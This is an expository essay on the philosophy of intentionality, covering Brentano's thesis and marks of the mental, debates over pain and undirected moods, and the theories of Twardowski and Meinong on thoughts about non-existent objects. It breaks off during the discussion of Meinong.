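# Intentionality: Brentano's Thesis, Chisholm's Account of Believing and Dennett's Intentional Stance

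## What "intentionality" means

Intentionality is the property of being about something, as thoughts, beliefs, desires and fears are. A belief that it will rain tomorrow is about tomorrow's weather. A man searching his coat pockets for his key is looking for that key even if it is somewhere else. A child can be afraid of ghosts even though there are none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* glosses the term as "aboutness", and philosophers also speak of a mental state as directed at its object. The intentional object of a state is whatever the state is about, such as tomorrow's weather, the key or ghosts, whether or not it exists.

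Much of the world isn't about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the examples of the heart, which pumps blood, and the stomach, which digests food. Physical dealings with things also have conditions that thinking seems not to have. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that you can look for a man who isn't there, but you can't hang him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality in Ancient Philosophy* repeats this remark and adds that anyone you greet has some particular height, but you can think of a person without thinking of a person of any particular height. The problem of intentionality is, roughly, what sort of connection holds between a mind and a thing if the thing may be absent, unreal or only half specified.

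### Intentionality, intending and intensionality

The term "intentionality" is unfortunate because "intentional" means "on purpose" in everyday English, and the philosophical sense has almost nothing to do with that. In philosophy, a state is intentional if it is about something. An intention to repaint the kitchen counts, since nobody can intend without intending something. Beliefs, hopes, judgements, love and hatred also count, though most of them involve no plan of action. Someone who believes that it will rain, for example, need not intend to do anything.

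Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of words and sentences. Logicians use "extension" for the collection of things an expression is true of. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, because the creatures with hearts are the creatures with kidneys. The two phrases still differ in meaning, and logicians call this further element "intension". The truth of many sentences depends only on extensions, but the truth of an intensional sentence also depends on how the speaker picks things out, as Christmas (1998) explains in *Intensionality*.

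People confuse the two words partly because the two features often occur together. Sentences that describe somebody's beliefs are usually intensional. But intentionality is a feature of minds, while intensionality is a feature of sentences, including some that describe nobody's state of mind. Quine's example is "Giorgione was so called because of his size". The word "so" refers to the name itself, so replacing "Giorgione" with the painter's other name, "Barbarelli", makes the sentence false, since he wasn't called "Barbarelli" for his size.

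### Attitude and content

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* opens with the examples "Galileo believes that the earth moves" and "Pia hopes that it will rain." In each, the verb gives the attitude (believing, hoping) and the that-clause gives the content, which is what the person believes or hopes. Either can change without the other. Pia could dread that it will rain, or hope that it will snow.

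Philosophers call states of this kind propositional attitudes, a term they often credit to Bertrand Russell. A proposition is something true or false that people can express in different words. Galileo might have said "La terra si muove", and an English speaker who sincerely says "the earth moves" shares his belief. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Gottlob Frege, the German logician, took them to be abstract objects that exist outside space and outside any particular mind. Russell once held a similar view, but in 1918 he declared that "obviously propositions are nothing". On either view, we can still distinguish an attitude from its content.

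Attitudes also differ in what counts as success. A belief is true if the world is already the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. This contrast, usually called "direction of fit", explains why beliefs and desires work so well together in predicting what people do. We make such predictions all day without noticing. Suppose Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays away. If he believes instead that she is abroad, or if he longs to see her, the prediction reverses.

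Some intentional states fit the pattern badly. It isn't obvious, for example, that the search of the man looking for his key involves a proposition. Quine proposed reading "looking for" as "endeavouring to find", which brings back a hidden clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* records the objection that this analysis is incomplete, because the verbs for searching are not all synonyms. In such cases "content" is used slightly more loosely, to mean the way the state presents its object. Lois Lane can be looking for Superman and not for Clark Kent, though they are the same man, because she thinks of him in one way and not the other.

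### Two rules that belief sentences break

Two simple rules of logic go wrong when somebody's beliefs are the topic.

The substitution rule concerns names. If $a$ and $b$ are two names for the same thing, then swapping one for the other cannot turn a truth into a falsehood:

$$a = b,\quad F(a)\quad\therefore\quad F(b)$$

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are Greek names for the planet Venus, the first as seen in the evening and the second as seen in the morning. "Hesperus is shining" obeys the rule because, if it is true, "Phosphorus is shining" is also true, whatever anybody knows about astronomy.

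Suppose Ava sees the planet one evening. She knows it is called "Hesperus", but she thinks "Phosphorus" is the name of a different planet, which she can't see and believes isn't shining. "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is true, but "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" seems to be false, even though the two sentences differ only in which name they use for the same planet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* sets out an argument against saying that Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining but fails to realise it. The argument uses Lois Lane and her two names for Superman, but it also applies to Ava. She understands the sentence "Phosphorus is not shining" and sincerely accepts it. If people believe what they sincerely and competently accept, a principle that Saul Kripke called disquotation, then Ava believes that Phosphorus is not shining.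 If swapping the names is also legitimate, she believes that Phosphorus is shining too. She would then believe a proposition and its negation, which would make her irrational. But there is nothing wrong with Ava's reasoning. She only lacks one fact about the sky, so the swap must be illegitimate.

The argument is good but not conclusive, since each premise has had its critics. Kripke suspected that the fault lies in our whole practice of reporting beliefs. Nathan Salmon argued in 1986 that substitution only seems to fail, and that swapping the names never changes the truth value. This is a minority position with a real weakness, because Salmon has to explain away a judgement that nearly every speaker makes.

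The existence rule takes us from a claim about a named thing to the claim that there is such a thing:

$$F(a)\quad\therefore\quad \exists x\,F(x)$$

A rule of logic lets us infer "something is $F$" from "$a$ is $F$". If Hesperus is shining, something is shining. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, there was somebody whom she kissed. But "The farmer believes that Zeus is angry" does not seem to imply that there is something the farmer believes to be angry, because there is no Zeus. Similarly, John may believe that angels have wings although there are no angels for him to hold the belief about. Some philosophers accept the inference in every case, but they then have to say that there are things that do not exist.

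The existence rule causes trouble with things that exist, such as sloops, as well as with gods and angels. A man who says "I want a sloop" may want, in Quine's phrase, mere "relief from slooplessness", in which case there is no particular sloop that he wants. So "he wants a sloop" does not imply "there is a sloop that he wants". Owning a sloop or bumping into one, by contrast, always involves a particular sloop.

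### Frege's explanation

Frege gave the classic account of the first failure in 1892. He distinguished a name's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference but different senses, perhaps something like "the star that appears in the evening" and "the star that appears in the morning". In an ordinary sentence, both names stand for the planet. After "Ava believes that", Frege held, each name stands for its ordinary sense instead. The names therefore stand for different things in the two reports about Ava, so the substitution rule doesn't apply to them. The distinction also explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be news to somebody when "Hesperus is Hesperus" can't. The two names have the same reference, so the first sentence is true, but it can still be informative because their senses differ.

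Frege's account has trouble with some ordinary belief reports. If Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics," his word "I" is tied to his first-person way of thinking of himself, and Alice surely doesn't think of him in that way. A similar problem arises if many people believe that Bob Smith will solve the problem. Each may think of him differently, and a speaker who reports their shared belief can hardly be expected to capture all of those ways of thinking. Defenders of Frege have replied that the believer's way of thinking need only be suitably similar to the speaker's, but they then have to explain what makes two ways of thinking suitably similar.

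A Fregean can still give up the claim that words switch reference and keep the underlying idea that what a person believes depends on how she thinks of a thing as well as on which thing it is. Ava thinks of one planet in two ways, and a list of planets would not include that fact.

### Where the word comes from

The word "intentionality" comes from the Latin verb *tendere*, to stretch or aim, and suggests a mind aimed at something as a drawn bow is aimed at a target. The image is much older than the technical term. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato compares someone who believes falsely to a bad archer who misses the mark.

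In medieval logic an *intentio* was roughly what we now call a concept. Logicians sorted these into levels. The concept of a dog applies to dogs, which are outside the mind, while the concept of a species applies to concepts such as that of a dog. The Latin word was used to translate Arabic terms, including *ma'na*, and for much of the twentieth century the standard history of "intentionality" began with Arabic philosophy. Herbert Spiegelberg, who proposed that history in 1933, thought earlier Latin writers had used *intentio* only for practical intentions.

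He was wrong about that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Augustine had already used *intentio* in *On the Trinity* for what directs a person's sight to an object and keeps it fixed there. His theory of vision drew on the Stoics, who described a cone of tensed air stretching from the eye to the thing seen. Their Greek verb for this stretching is a cognate of *intendere*. Franz Brentano, an Austrian philosopher, revived the scholastic vocabulary in 1874, and his student Edmund Husserl did the most to spread it.

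### Three claims that are easy to run together

Brentano's revival came with a bundle of claims, and much confusion about intentionality comes from treating them as one:

- Mental states are directed at objects.
- The objects need not exist.
- Directedness marks off the mental: every mental state has it, and nothing else does.

Someone can accept that thought always has an object and still deny that the object can be unreal. Parmenides seems to have done this in the early fifth century BCE. On one common reading of his poem, he held that nobody can think of what is not. The sophist Gorgias answered with the example of a chariot team racing across the sea, which we can think of even though no such team exists. Most people will side with Gorgias, but he would not have needed an example if the possibility of unreal objects followed from the idea of directedness.

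The two claims are harder to separate if "directed at" names a genuine relation, like kissing, which needs something at each end. The frightened child's fear would then need an object, and since there is no ghost, anyone who reads directedness this way has to supply an object of an unusual kind. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Brentano's own versions of the claims as hard to separate. The weaker wording in the list above doesn't require such an object, because it leaves open what sort of thing directedness is.

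Brentano's thesis is the claim that directedness marks off the mental. Thoughts about ghosts and Zeus give good reason to think that some mental states have unreal objects, but they are not evidence for this thesis, because they don't show whether a toothache is about anything or whether something without a mind could be. Tim Crane's *Intentionality* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the thesis into two claims, that all mental states have intentionality and that only mental states do. Undirected anxiety seems to be a counterexample to the first. Books seem to be a counterexample to the second, since a book has no mind but its sentences are about things. A person could accept either claim and reject the other.

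Brentano wanted a criterion that would separate psychology from the physical sciences, so in 1874 he asked what all mental phenomena have in common that no physical phenomenon has. In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm, who did much to introduce Brentano to American readers, moved the question from minds to language. He asked which logical peculiarities distinguish the sentences we use to describe beliefs and other attitudes, and whether descriptions of behaviour could replace those sentences. Daniel Dennett took over this concern with language in his first book, in 1969, but wanted to show that no unbridgeable gulf separates the mental from the physical. From 1971 he developed a different question, about when treating a thing as though it had beliefs and desires helps to predict what it will do. This question applies to people, animals and machines, and one can start to answer it before settling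 what beliefs are made of.

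## Brentano's claim that everything mental, and nothing physical, is directed at an object

Brentano planned *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* as a work in six books and published the first two in 1874. The rest were to cover presentations, judgements, emotions and the will, and finally the relation of mind to body and the immortality of the soul. He first had to define psychology. The older definition, "the science of the soul", assumes that there are souls. Brentano preferred "the science of mental phenomena", because a psychologist can study hearing, hoping and grieving without deciding whether a soul does them. By "empirical" in the title, he meant that psychology starts from experience, above all from each person's experience of their own mental life. Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, warns that the word has little to do with laboratories.

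The new definition needed a boundary with natural science, which, as Sajama and Kamppinen point out, was already well developed. Brentano draws this boundary in the first chapter of Book II, where he first divides all the data of consciousness into two classes, the physical and the mental. He then surveys several ways of telling them apart, as McAlister describes in *Franz Brentano and Intentional Inexistence*.

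### What Brentano meant by "physical phenomena"

Brentano explained the distinction between mental and physical phenomena through examples. His mental phenomena include hearing a tone, seeing a coloured object, remembering, doubting, drawing a conclusion, admiration and despair. His physical phenomena include a colour, a shape, a landscape that I see, a chord that I hear, and the warmth or smell that I sense. Most readers today expect a different division, with minds on one side and tables, atoms and brains on the other.

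When someone hears a chord, the hearing is a mental phenomenon and the chord is a physical one. The same is true when she only imagines the chord. Brentano could call even an imagined chord physical, odd as that sounds, because "phenomenon" means appearance. He was classifying what appears in experience, and he called the acts mental and what appears in them physical.

Atoms and tables are neither mental nor physical phenomena in Brentano's sense. He thought that something real causes us to experience colours and sounds, but that we never experience it as it is in itself. On his view, natural scientists study appearances and explain their order by assuming that forces act in a world extended in space and time. Peter Simons named this position "methodological phenomenalism". Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, adopts the label and distinguishes the position from phenomenalism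 proper, the doctrine that the world is built out of appearances. Brentano rejected that doctrine but thought that science could proceed as though it were true.

The second half of Brentano's thesis, that nothing physical is directed at an object, is therefore a claim about colours, sounds and warmth. It is easy to accept, since a patch of red isn't about anything. But Brentano's contrast between mental and physical phenomena doesn't settle whether a brain state could be about something. Moran (1996), in *Brentano's Thesis*, concludes that neither side in the dispute over materialism can claim Brentano's support. Moran also notes that Brentano was less emphatic that *only* mental phenomena are directed at objects than that *all* of them are.

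### Six marks of the mental

In *Brentano's Concept of Mind*, Kriegel counts six features that Brentano, in this chapter, attributes to all mental phenomena and only to them.

Brentano begins with presentations, which are acts in which something appears to someone, as when she sees, pictures or merely thinks of it. Every mental phenomenon, he claims, either is a presentation or rests on one, because nobody can judge, want or fear a thing that isn't before her mind in some way. The German word, *Vorstellung*, has no good English equivalent. Rancurello (1966), in *Brentano's Empirical Psychology*, an early translation of the book, uses "imagination", which can mislead, since hearing a real trumpet is also a presentation.

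The psychologist J. B. Meyer had objected that the lower animals have feelings and desires without any presentations. Brentano thought this disagreement was mostly about words. Meyer used "presentation" only for a richer state, in which a creature begins to trace a change in itself to some outside cause. For Brentano, an animal has a presentation as soon as anything appears to it, so in his sense Meyer's animals have them too. Brentano kept the criterion that every mental phenomenon either is a presentation or rests on one, but he was dissatisfied with it because it divides mental phenomena into two groups.

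Brentano next considers whether extension separates the physical from the mental. Descartes had treated the mind as unextended, and the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain had recently written that a pleasure has no length, breadth or thickness. Brentano reports two objections. Many psychologists held that sounds and smells have no location when we first experience them, and that we learn to place them by association. But we also learn to place anger in an enraged lion, so a location acquired in this way can't mark a phenomenon as physical. Other writers said that some mental phenomena do appear in space, such as a pain in the foot, which people sometimes go on feeling after an amputation. Brentano suspected that this second group was confused, and believed that all mental phenomena appear without extension. Still, the criterion is too disputed to draw a clear line, and it describes mental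 phenomena only by what they lack.

Brentano then looks for a positive characteristic, in the paragraph he is remembered for. Every mental phenomenon, he says, is characterised by what the medieval scholastics called "the intentional (or mental) inexistence of an object". He also calls this "reference to a content", "direction toward an object" and "immanent objectivity", among other phrases, and concedes that they aren't wholly unambiguous. He puts it more plainly: "Every mental phenomenon includes something as an object within itself". How it does so varies. In judging we affirm or deny something, in loving we love something, and in desiring we desire something. He adds that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this.

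The fourth mark is that we know mental phenomena through inner perception and physical phenomena only through outer perception. This threatens to be circular, since inner perception seems to be just the perception of what is mental. Brentano replied that inner perception is also distinctive because it is immediately evident and cannot deceive us. A person may be wrong that a bell is ringing, but not, he thought, that she hears a ringing. Inner perception also differs from deliberately observing oneself. Someone who turns his full attention on his own rage has already calmed down a little, so he can no longer observe the rage he had. Inner perception is the awareness he had of that rage before he tried to observe it.

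The fifth mark is existence. According to Brentano, joy, knowledge and desire really exist, while colours, tones and warmth exist only as appearances to someone. Bain argued for the stronger claim that it is a contradiction to suppose an unperceived tree, because we can think of a tree only as perceived. Brentano agreed that colours don't exist outside the mind, but he rejected this argument. Someone who tastes a piece of white sugar does not taste it *as* white, and likewise someone who can think only of trees she has perceived need not think of them *as* perceived by her. Bain's reasoning would also show that no mental life exists except one's own. So for Brentano the idea of a mind-independent colour is not contradictory, though no such colours happen to exist.

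Brentano's last mark of the mental is unity. A person who sees, hears and smells at once can assign the colour, the sound and the smell to three different things, but she has to take the seeing, the hearing and the smelling as parts of one phenomenon. Brentano kept this idea from Herbert Spencer's claim that bodily processes occur simultaneously while mental changes occur one at a time. He thought the claim itself was false. People often think of a thing and want it in the same moment, and Spencer himself admitted that a tune would run in his head on walks while he was reflecting on something else.

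### Why directedness ranks first

At the end of the chapter, Brentano says that intentional inexistence is undoubtedly the mark that best characterises mental phenomena, but he does not explain why. Greater accuracy can't be the reason, because on his view all six marks pick out exactly the same phenomena.

Directedness is a better mark of the mental than the first two because it is a positive feature and doesn't divide mental phenomena into two groups. But the last three marks also meet both conditions, so preferring directedness to them takes a further reason. Kriegel finds one in later chapters, where Brentano classifies mental phenomena by the way each kind refers to its object. Brentano himself says that nothing separates the mental from the physical more than the presence of an object within it, and that *for this reason* the main classes differ in how the object is present. Kriegel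 compares this with birds. If all birds, and nothing else, were feathered bipeds, this feature would distinguish birds from everything else, but not one species of bird from another. Avian DNA does both, which makes it a better candidate for what being a bird consists in. Similarly, directedness distinguishes the mental from the physical and also one kind of mental phenomenon from another, while inner perception, existence and unity do only the first.

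The opening chapter of the *Psychology*, however, never mentions directedness, and Brentano introduces his subject there as whatever we know by inner perception. Kriegel proposes that the two marks do different jobs: we use inner perception to pick out the phenomena we are talking about, and directedness is what they turn out to have in common. Similarly, people picked out water as the clear, drinkable liquid around them long before anyone knew that it was H₂O. The proposal borrows a theory that Saul Kripke worked out a century later, and Kriegel grants that Brentano never states it. It explains why Brentano seems to favour two different marks. But it also makes the high rank of directedness depend on the later classification, so a reader who rejects the classification loses the best reason for the ranking.

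### Presenting, affirming and fearing the rain

Brentano's classification has three classes: presentation, judgement, and what he called the phenomena of love and hate.

A farmer with cut hay lying in her field can picture rain without taking any view on whether it is raining. Brentano calls this a presentation. If she looks out of the window and judges that it is raining, then for Brentano she accepts rain as existing, and if the sky is clear she rejects it. She can also fear rain, even under a cloudless sky, and then it appears to her as something bad. Rain is the object in all three cases. The judgement and the fear each include a presentation of rain and add something to it.

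In Brentano's theory, to judge is to accept or reject an object, and propositions play no part. Frege and Russell instead treated judging as a relation to a proposition, such as the proposition that it is raining, and their account became the normal one in the next century. Brentano rewrote the standard forms of sentence to fit his theory. To judge that some man is sick is to accept a sick man, and to judge that all men are mortal is to reject a non-mortal man. He counted perception as judgement too, because to see a laptop on a desk is to accept that the laptop is really there.

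The third class covers joy, grief, pleasure, pain, wishes and decisions, because Brentano thought each involves taking something as good or bad. Kant, Hamilton and many others had separated feeling from will, and had put presenting and judging together under cognition. Brentano separated presenting from judging, and he joined feeling to will because he found a continuous series of states between those two. Someone who has lost a thing may grieve over it, long for it, hope to recover it and finally resolve to get it back, and it is hard to say where in that series feeling stops and willing begins.

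A farmer may fear rain that never falls, yet that rain is the object of her fear as much as the rain outside the window is the object of her judgement. What Brentano could mean by calling the feared rain an object depends on how one reads "intentional inexistence".

### Two readings of "inexistence"

The phrase can be read to mean either that the object exists *in* the mental act or that the object may fail to exist. Philosophers writing in English took the second reading for granted during much of the twentieth century, but recent scholars mostly favour the first, which the text strongly supports.

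Moran traces Brentano's term "inexistence" to the scholastic Latin *inesse*, to be in or dwell in something, as a quality is in the thing that has it. On this reading, the prefix "in-" means "within" rather than "not". Brentano's other phrases fit this meaning. "Immanent objectivity" means being an object within the act, and he says that a mental phenomenon includes an object "within itself". His footnote to the passage also supports this reading, since he cites Aristotle, for whom the senses take in the form of what they sense without its matter, and Aquinas, who taught that the object of thought is in the thinker and the object of love in the lover. He adds that Anselm's argument for the existence of God is a fallacy, because Anselm treated existence in the mind as though it were existence in reality. That remark would make no sense if mental inexistence were a way of not existing.

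The strongest evidence comes a few pages later, where Brentano contrasts two ways of existing. He writes that colours and tones have only phenomenal and intentional existence, while acts such as knowing and desiring also have real existence. Crane adds that the famous passage doesn't distinguish existing objects of thought, such as a racehorse, from non-existent ones, such as Pegasus. On his reading, Brentano had no reason to do so there because all the objects he was discussing were appearances.

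Crane is partly responding to a milder misreading of Brentano, which gets the doctrine roughly right but the motive wrong. Gabriel Segal described Brentano as troubled by thoughts about unicorns, and as inventing objects that exist only in the mind to deal with them. According to Crane, Brentano did hold in 1874 that the objects of thought exist only in the mind, but he held this of all of them, not just nonexistent ones like unicorns, because he thought that science deals only with appearances.

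The book's publishing history helps explain why the other reading spread. In 1911 Brentano reissued part of Book II with an appendix saying that a thinker must exist but the object of his thinking need not. His follower Oskar Kraus printed the old text and the new remarks together in 1924, with his own footnotes, which Crane considers often misleading. The English translation of 1973 followed Kraus's edition. Someone who read only parts of the book could easily mistake a view from 1911 for an explanation of a phrase from 1874.

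By the time that translation appeared, most American philosophers already knew Brentano through Chisholm's version of the thesis, which was about sentences. One of Chisholm's tests was whether a sentence can be true when the thing it names does not exist. In 1960, Quine credited Brentano with a thesis about vocabulary and illustrated it with the verb "hunt", though hunting isn't a mental phenomenon. Crane infers that Quine took his reading of Brentano entirely from Chisholm. Donald Davidson later explained Brentano's meaning in terms of verbs that express propositional attitudes, a notion that Russell introduced in 1904, thirty years after Brentano's book. Moran points out that Brentano did not use the noun "intentionality".

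Even those who take the text literally disagree about what it says. Crane treats Brentano's various phrases as names for one feature. Tănăsescu argues that they name different features, because direction toward an object does not apply to sensations, and so the famous description does not cover everything mental. If Tănăsescu is right, Brentano could claim in 1874 only that everything mental contains an object. The modern debate is about direction toward an object, and sensations are the hardest case there.

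### Hamilton on feeling

Brentano knew that feelings were the most likely exception to his claim. The Scottish philosopher William Hamilton also held that we cannot think without thinking of something or desire without desiring something, but he thought pleasure and pain were different. In feeling, he said, the mind is "fused into one" with its state instead of contemplating it as an object, so a feeling contains only what is "subjectively subjective". Seron (2018) nonetheless reads Brentano's whole theory as a more sophisticated variant of Hamilton's doctrine that our knowledge is always relative.

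Brentano's first reply appeals to ordinary speech. We say that we are pleased *about* something or grieve *over* something, so at least some feelings have objects. He is right, but this shows only that Hamilton overstated his case.

Brentano also objects to Hamilton's wording. He argues that if a feeling is fused with something, there must be two things to fuse, and that it is senseless to speak of a subject where there is no object. This isn't very convincing, because Hamilton was using a metaphor and could still claim without it that a throbbing pain isn't about anything.

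Brentano's more interesting reply concedes that the object of a feeling need not be external. When I hear a beautiful sound, my pleasure may be pleasure in the hearing, and perhaps the pleasure even has itself as an object in a certain way. This fits his general view that every mental act includes a secondary awareness of itself, as well as awareness of its main object. But the reply would save the thesis only by weakening it. If a state needs no object except itself, then "every mental state has an object" no longer excludes anything that Hamilton believed. Brentano also did not think that self-awareness could occur on its own, since the person who enjoys the hearing is still hearing a sound.

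### Pain

Brentano's answer is strongest on cuts and burns, where there seems to be a pain and nothing else. He argues that the word "pain" covers two things. One is a quality that appears in the hand or the foot, which he counts as a physical phenomenon because it belongs with colour and warmth. The other is the feeling of displeasure, which is mental and has that quality as its object. Nobody confuses the two in hearing, because we have separate words for a chord and the enjoyment of it. Brentano compares "pain" to "healthy", which we apply in different senses to a body, to food and to the colour of a face.

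The distinction also explains pain in an amputated foot. Some psychologists had held that a pain is a mental state, that inner perception of it is infallible, and that it is in the foot. They could not hold all three once the foot was gone, and sceptics took the case as evidence against inner perception. On Brentano's analysis, the displeasure was never in the foot. The quality appears to be there, and that appearance can mislead like any other.

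I think this is right that a pain usually seems to be *somewhere*. But it leaves a strange object in the foot, a quality that exists only in being felt. Later defenders of the thesis have looked for a more ordinary object. In *Intentionality as the Mark of the Mental* (1998), Tim Crane takes a pain in the ankle to be an awareness of the ankle. The ankle is the pain's object. In the phantom case that object doesn't exist, but this is no more of a problem than a child's fear of ghosts, which don't exist either.

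Michael Tye, in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), goes further and argues that pain has content that can be true or false. A pain in the foot represents damage or disturbance there, so it is accurate if the foot is damaged, while a phantom pain is inaccurate.

Defenders of this view point out that if my fingertip hurts and is in my mouth, it doesn't follow that I have a pain in my mouth. It would follow if a pain were in the finger as a splinter is, but not if "a pain in my fingertip" describes where the pain represents the trouble as being. The example is suggestive, though critics can reply that the meaning of "in" varies, and that a hole in a shoe isn't in the box just because the shoe is.

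A worse problem for Tye is explaining why pain hurts. An X-ray and my belief that my foot is broken may both represent damage in the foot, but neither hurts. Tye can say that pain represents damage in a special, sensory way, but then much of the explanation comes from the way pain represents damage, and less from its content. Brentano can explain the hurting more easily because he puts it in his third class, as an attitude that takes its object to be bad, so he doesn't have to derive it from a representation of bodily damage. The two accounts might be combined, with bodily damage as the object and displeasure as the attitude to it.

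### Anxiety about nothing

Moods are a harder case because they don't even have a location. John Searle, in his book *Intentionality* (1983), denies that all mental states are directed, and gives as examples undirected anxiety and some forms of nervousness and elation. His test is that if a state is directed, we can distinguish it from what it is directed at, as we can distinguish a fear of snakes from the snakes. The phrase "an experience of anxiety" has a similar form, but the experience is the anxiety, so "of" doesn't introduce an object. Hamilton makes the same point using a metaphor of fusion.

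The test works against the claim that anxiety is directed at itself, but it doesn't show that anxiety has no other object. Crane argues that being anxious about nothing in particular is different from having anxiety that is directed at nothing. An anxious person hears the telephone as bad news and reads a short email as a reproach. When she says that she is anxious about "nothing", she means that she can't name a specific danger. Her mood may still be directed at something very general, such as her life or the world. Crane can say this because he doesn't require every directed state to have a content that fits into a that-clause. If directedness meant having a propositional attitude, this kind of anxiety would be a clear counterexample, since often no that-clause would describe what she is anxious about.

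Another possible reply is that the mood is only a readiness to have particular fears, such as one about the telephone and another about the email. The readiness would not be directed at anything, but it would fall outside Brentano's thesis, which concerns only mental phenomena, the things that appear in consciousness. But people in such a mood insist that they feel something even when they have none of these particular fears, and it would be presumptuous to tell them that they don't.

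The defence of Brentano's claim seems to me weaker for moods than for pain. Pain has an obvious candidate for its object, because we can ask where it hurts. "The world in general" could be called the object of any state, so no counterexample is possible if we allow it. A convincing defence would have to describe what a truly undirected mental state would be like and then show that anxiety isn't like that. One can at least reply to Searle that anxiety changes how everything else looks to the anxious person, which an undirected state would not obviously do.

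### Whether psychology needs a mark of the mental

Some philosophers think the search for a mark of the mental is misguided. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty noted that the two usual candidates each leave something out, since pains aren't about anything and beliefs have no felt quality. He suspected that beliefs and pains have nothing in common except our refusal to call them "physical". On his account, the category of the mental is an accident of the history of philosophy, so there is no reason to expect everything in it to share a single feature.

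The linguist Noam Chomsky objects to the search for a mark of the mental for a different reason. He argues that we use the word "mental" as we use "chemical", "optical" or "electrical", to point loosely at a range of phenomena that seem worth studying together. Nobody looks for a mark of the chemical. Chemists did their work without one, and the boundary of their field moved as they learned more. Chomsky sees no reason for psychologists to work differently.

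This is hard to fault as advice to a working science. Experimental psychologists have worked for more than a century on memory, vision and pain without agreeing on a definition of the mental, although Brentano thought that psychology couldn't get started without a clear boundary. But Chomsky's comparison shows only that psychologists can do without a mark of the mental, not that there is none. A person may still want to know what beliefs and pains have in common, even if no experiment depends on the answer.

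Rorty's doubt is more serious, but it assumes that pains aren't about anything, which Brentano, Crane and Tye deny. If one of their accounts of pain is right, Rorty's example fails. Brentano held that a classification should come from studying the things classified, never from "a priori construction". So on his own principles it is an open question whether pains and beliefs belong to one natural class, and neither side can settle it without studying them.

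## How a thought can be about something that does not exist

Suppose a child has read some Greek myths and is now thinking of Zeus. There is no Zeus, and this makes trouble for three claims that all look true:

- Thinking of something is a relation between the thinker and that thing.
- A relation holds only if both of its terms exist.
- People think of things that do not exist.

Any two of these claims imply that the third is false. Ordinary relations seem to require both terms to exist. In Brentano's example, if one house is larger than another, both houses must exist. So if thinking of Zeus is a relation of this sort, either Zeus exists or the child isn't thinking of him. Every theory in this section rejects or weakens one of the three claims, and faces a difficulty as a result.

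### The object inside the mind

Brentano's 1874 theory, read literally, avoids the conflict because it holds that every mental act contains its object. On this view, the Zeus the child thinks of does exist, though only in her mind, so nobody ever thinks of something that doesn't exist at all. In his lectures of the 1880s, Brentano called such objects "unreal". *Intentionality and Reference* (Taieb 2017) explains that he meant they exist but can neither cause anything nor be affected by anything.

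The obvious objection is that the child is thinking of a god who lives on a mountain, and nothing in her mind lives on a mountain, so she can't be thinking of a part of her own mind. The theory has even more trouble with thoughts about people who exist. Brentano gave it up around 1904, and he later remarked that it would be paradoxical "in the highest degree" if a man promised to marry an object of this unreal kind and then kept his promise by marrying a real person.

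Denial raises a further problem. Suppose the child grows up and correctly concludes that Zeus does not exist. If her thoughts of Zeus were always about something in her mind, she would be denying the existence of something that does exist, and so she would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kazimierz Twardowski* sets out this puzzle using the aether, which physicists once thought filled all of space. From 1889 onwards, philosophers such as Sigwart and Windelband attacked Brentano's theory of judgement over difficulties of this kind.

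### Twardowski's content and object

Kazimierz Twardowski, a student of Brentano's who later founded the Lvov-Warsaw school of philosophy, answered the puzzle in 1894. He argued that Brentano had failed to distinguish the content of a presentation from its object. The content is in the thinker's mind and lasts only as long as the act of thinking. The object is what she thinks of through that content, and it doesn't depend on her thinking. The object that the grown-up child rejects does not exist, but the content through which she thinks of it does.

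Twardowski explained the confusion by comparing it with an ambiguity in the phrase "painted landscape". The phrase can mean the hills an artist painted or her canvas, which isn't a landscape. Similarly, "the Zeus in the child's thought" can mean the god the child is thinking of or the content of the thought, which isn't a god. Twardowski also pointed out that two contents can have the same object, as when we think of Salzburg as the Roman town of Juvavum or as the birthplace of Mozart. This is close to Frege's distinction between sense and reference, except that Twardowski's contents are private mental items and Frege's senses are not.

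Interpreters disagree about whether Twardowski took thought to be directed at its content or its object. Michon, in *Twardowski on Content and Meaning*, says the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the object, a reading that fits his treatment of denial better. If the child's thought were directed at its content, she would again be thinking of something in her own mind.

If someone who denies that a thing exists is rejecting an object, there must always be an object for her to reject. Bernard Bolzano, from whom Twardowski borrowed much of his distinction between content and object, had allowed that some presentations have no object. Twardowski held that every presentation has an object, but that some of these objects do not exist. He therefore gave up the claim that a relation needs both of its terms to exist.

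Twardowski's main argument concerns names. Someone who says "oblique square" reveals that she is thinking, and her phrase has a meaning. Twardowski held that it also designates something, a thing with contradictory properties. He also argued that if thoughts of impossible things had no objects, a person thinking of a thirteen-sided dodecahedron would have an object before her mind until she noticed the contradiction, and would then lose it. This isn't very persuasive, because Bolzano could reply that she never had an object and only thought that she did. The argument from names is no better, because it assumes what is in dispute, that a meaningful name such as "Zeus" also names something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the theory has no non-circular argument in its favour.

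### Meinong's objects and Russell's objections

Alexius Meinong, another of Brentano's students, turned the idea into a general theory of objects in 1904. He seems to have supposed that for any group of properties there is an object that has them, though some of these objects don't exist. Zeus is a god, has a beard and throws thunderbolts, but he does not exist. On this view the child really is related to Zeus, the same god the Greeks worshipped. When she later says that he does not exist, she says something true about him.

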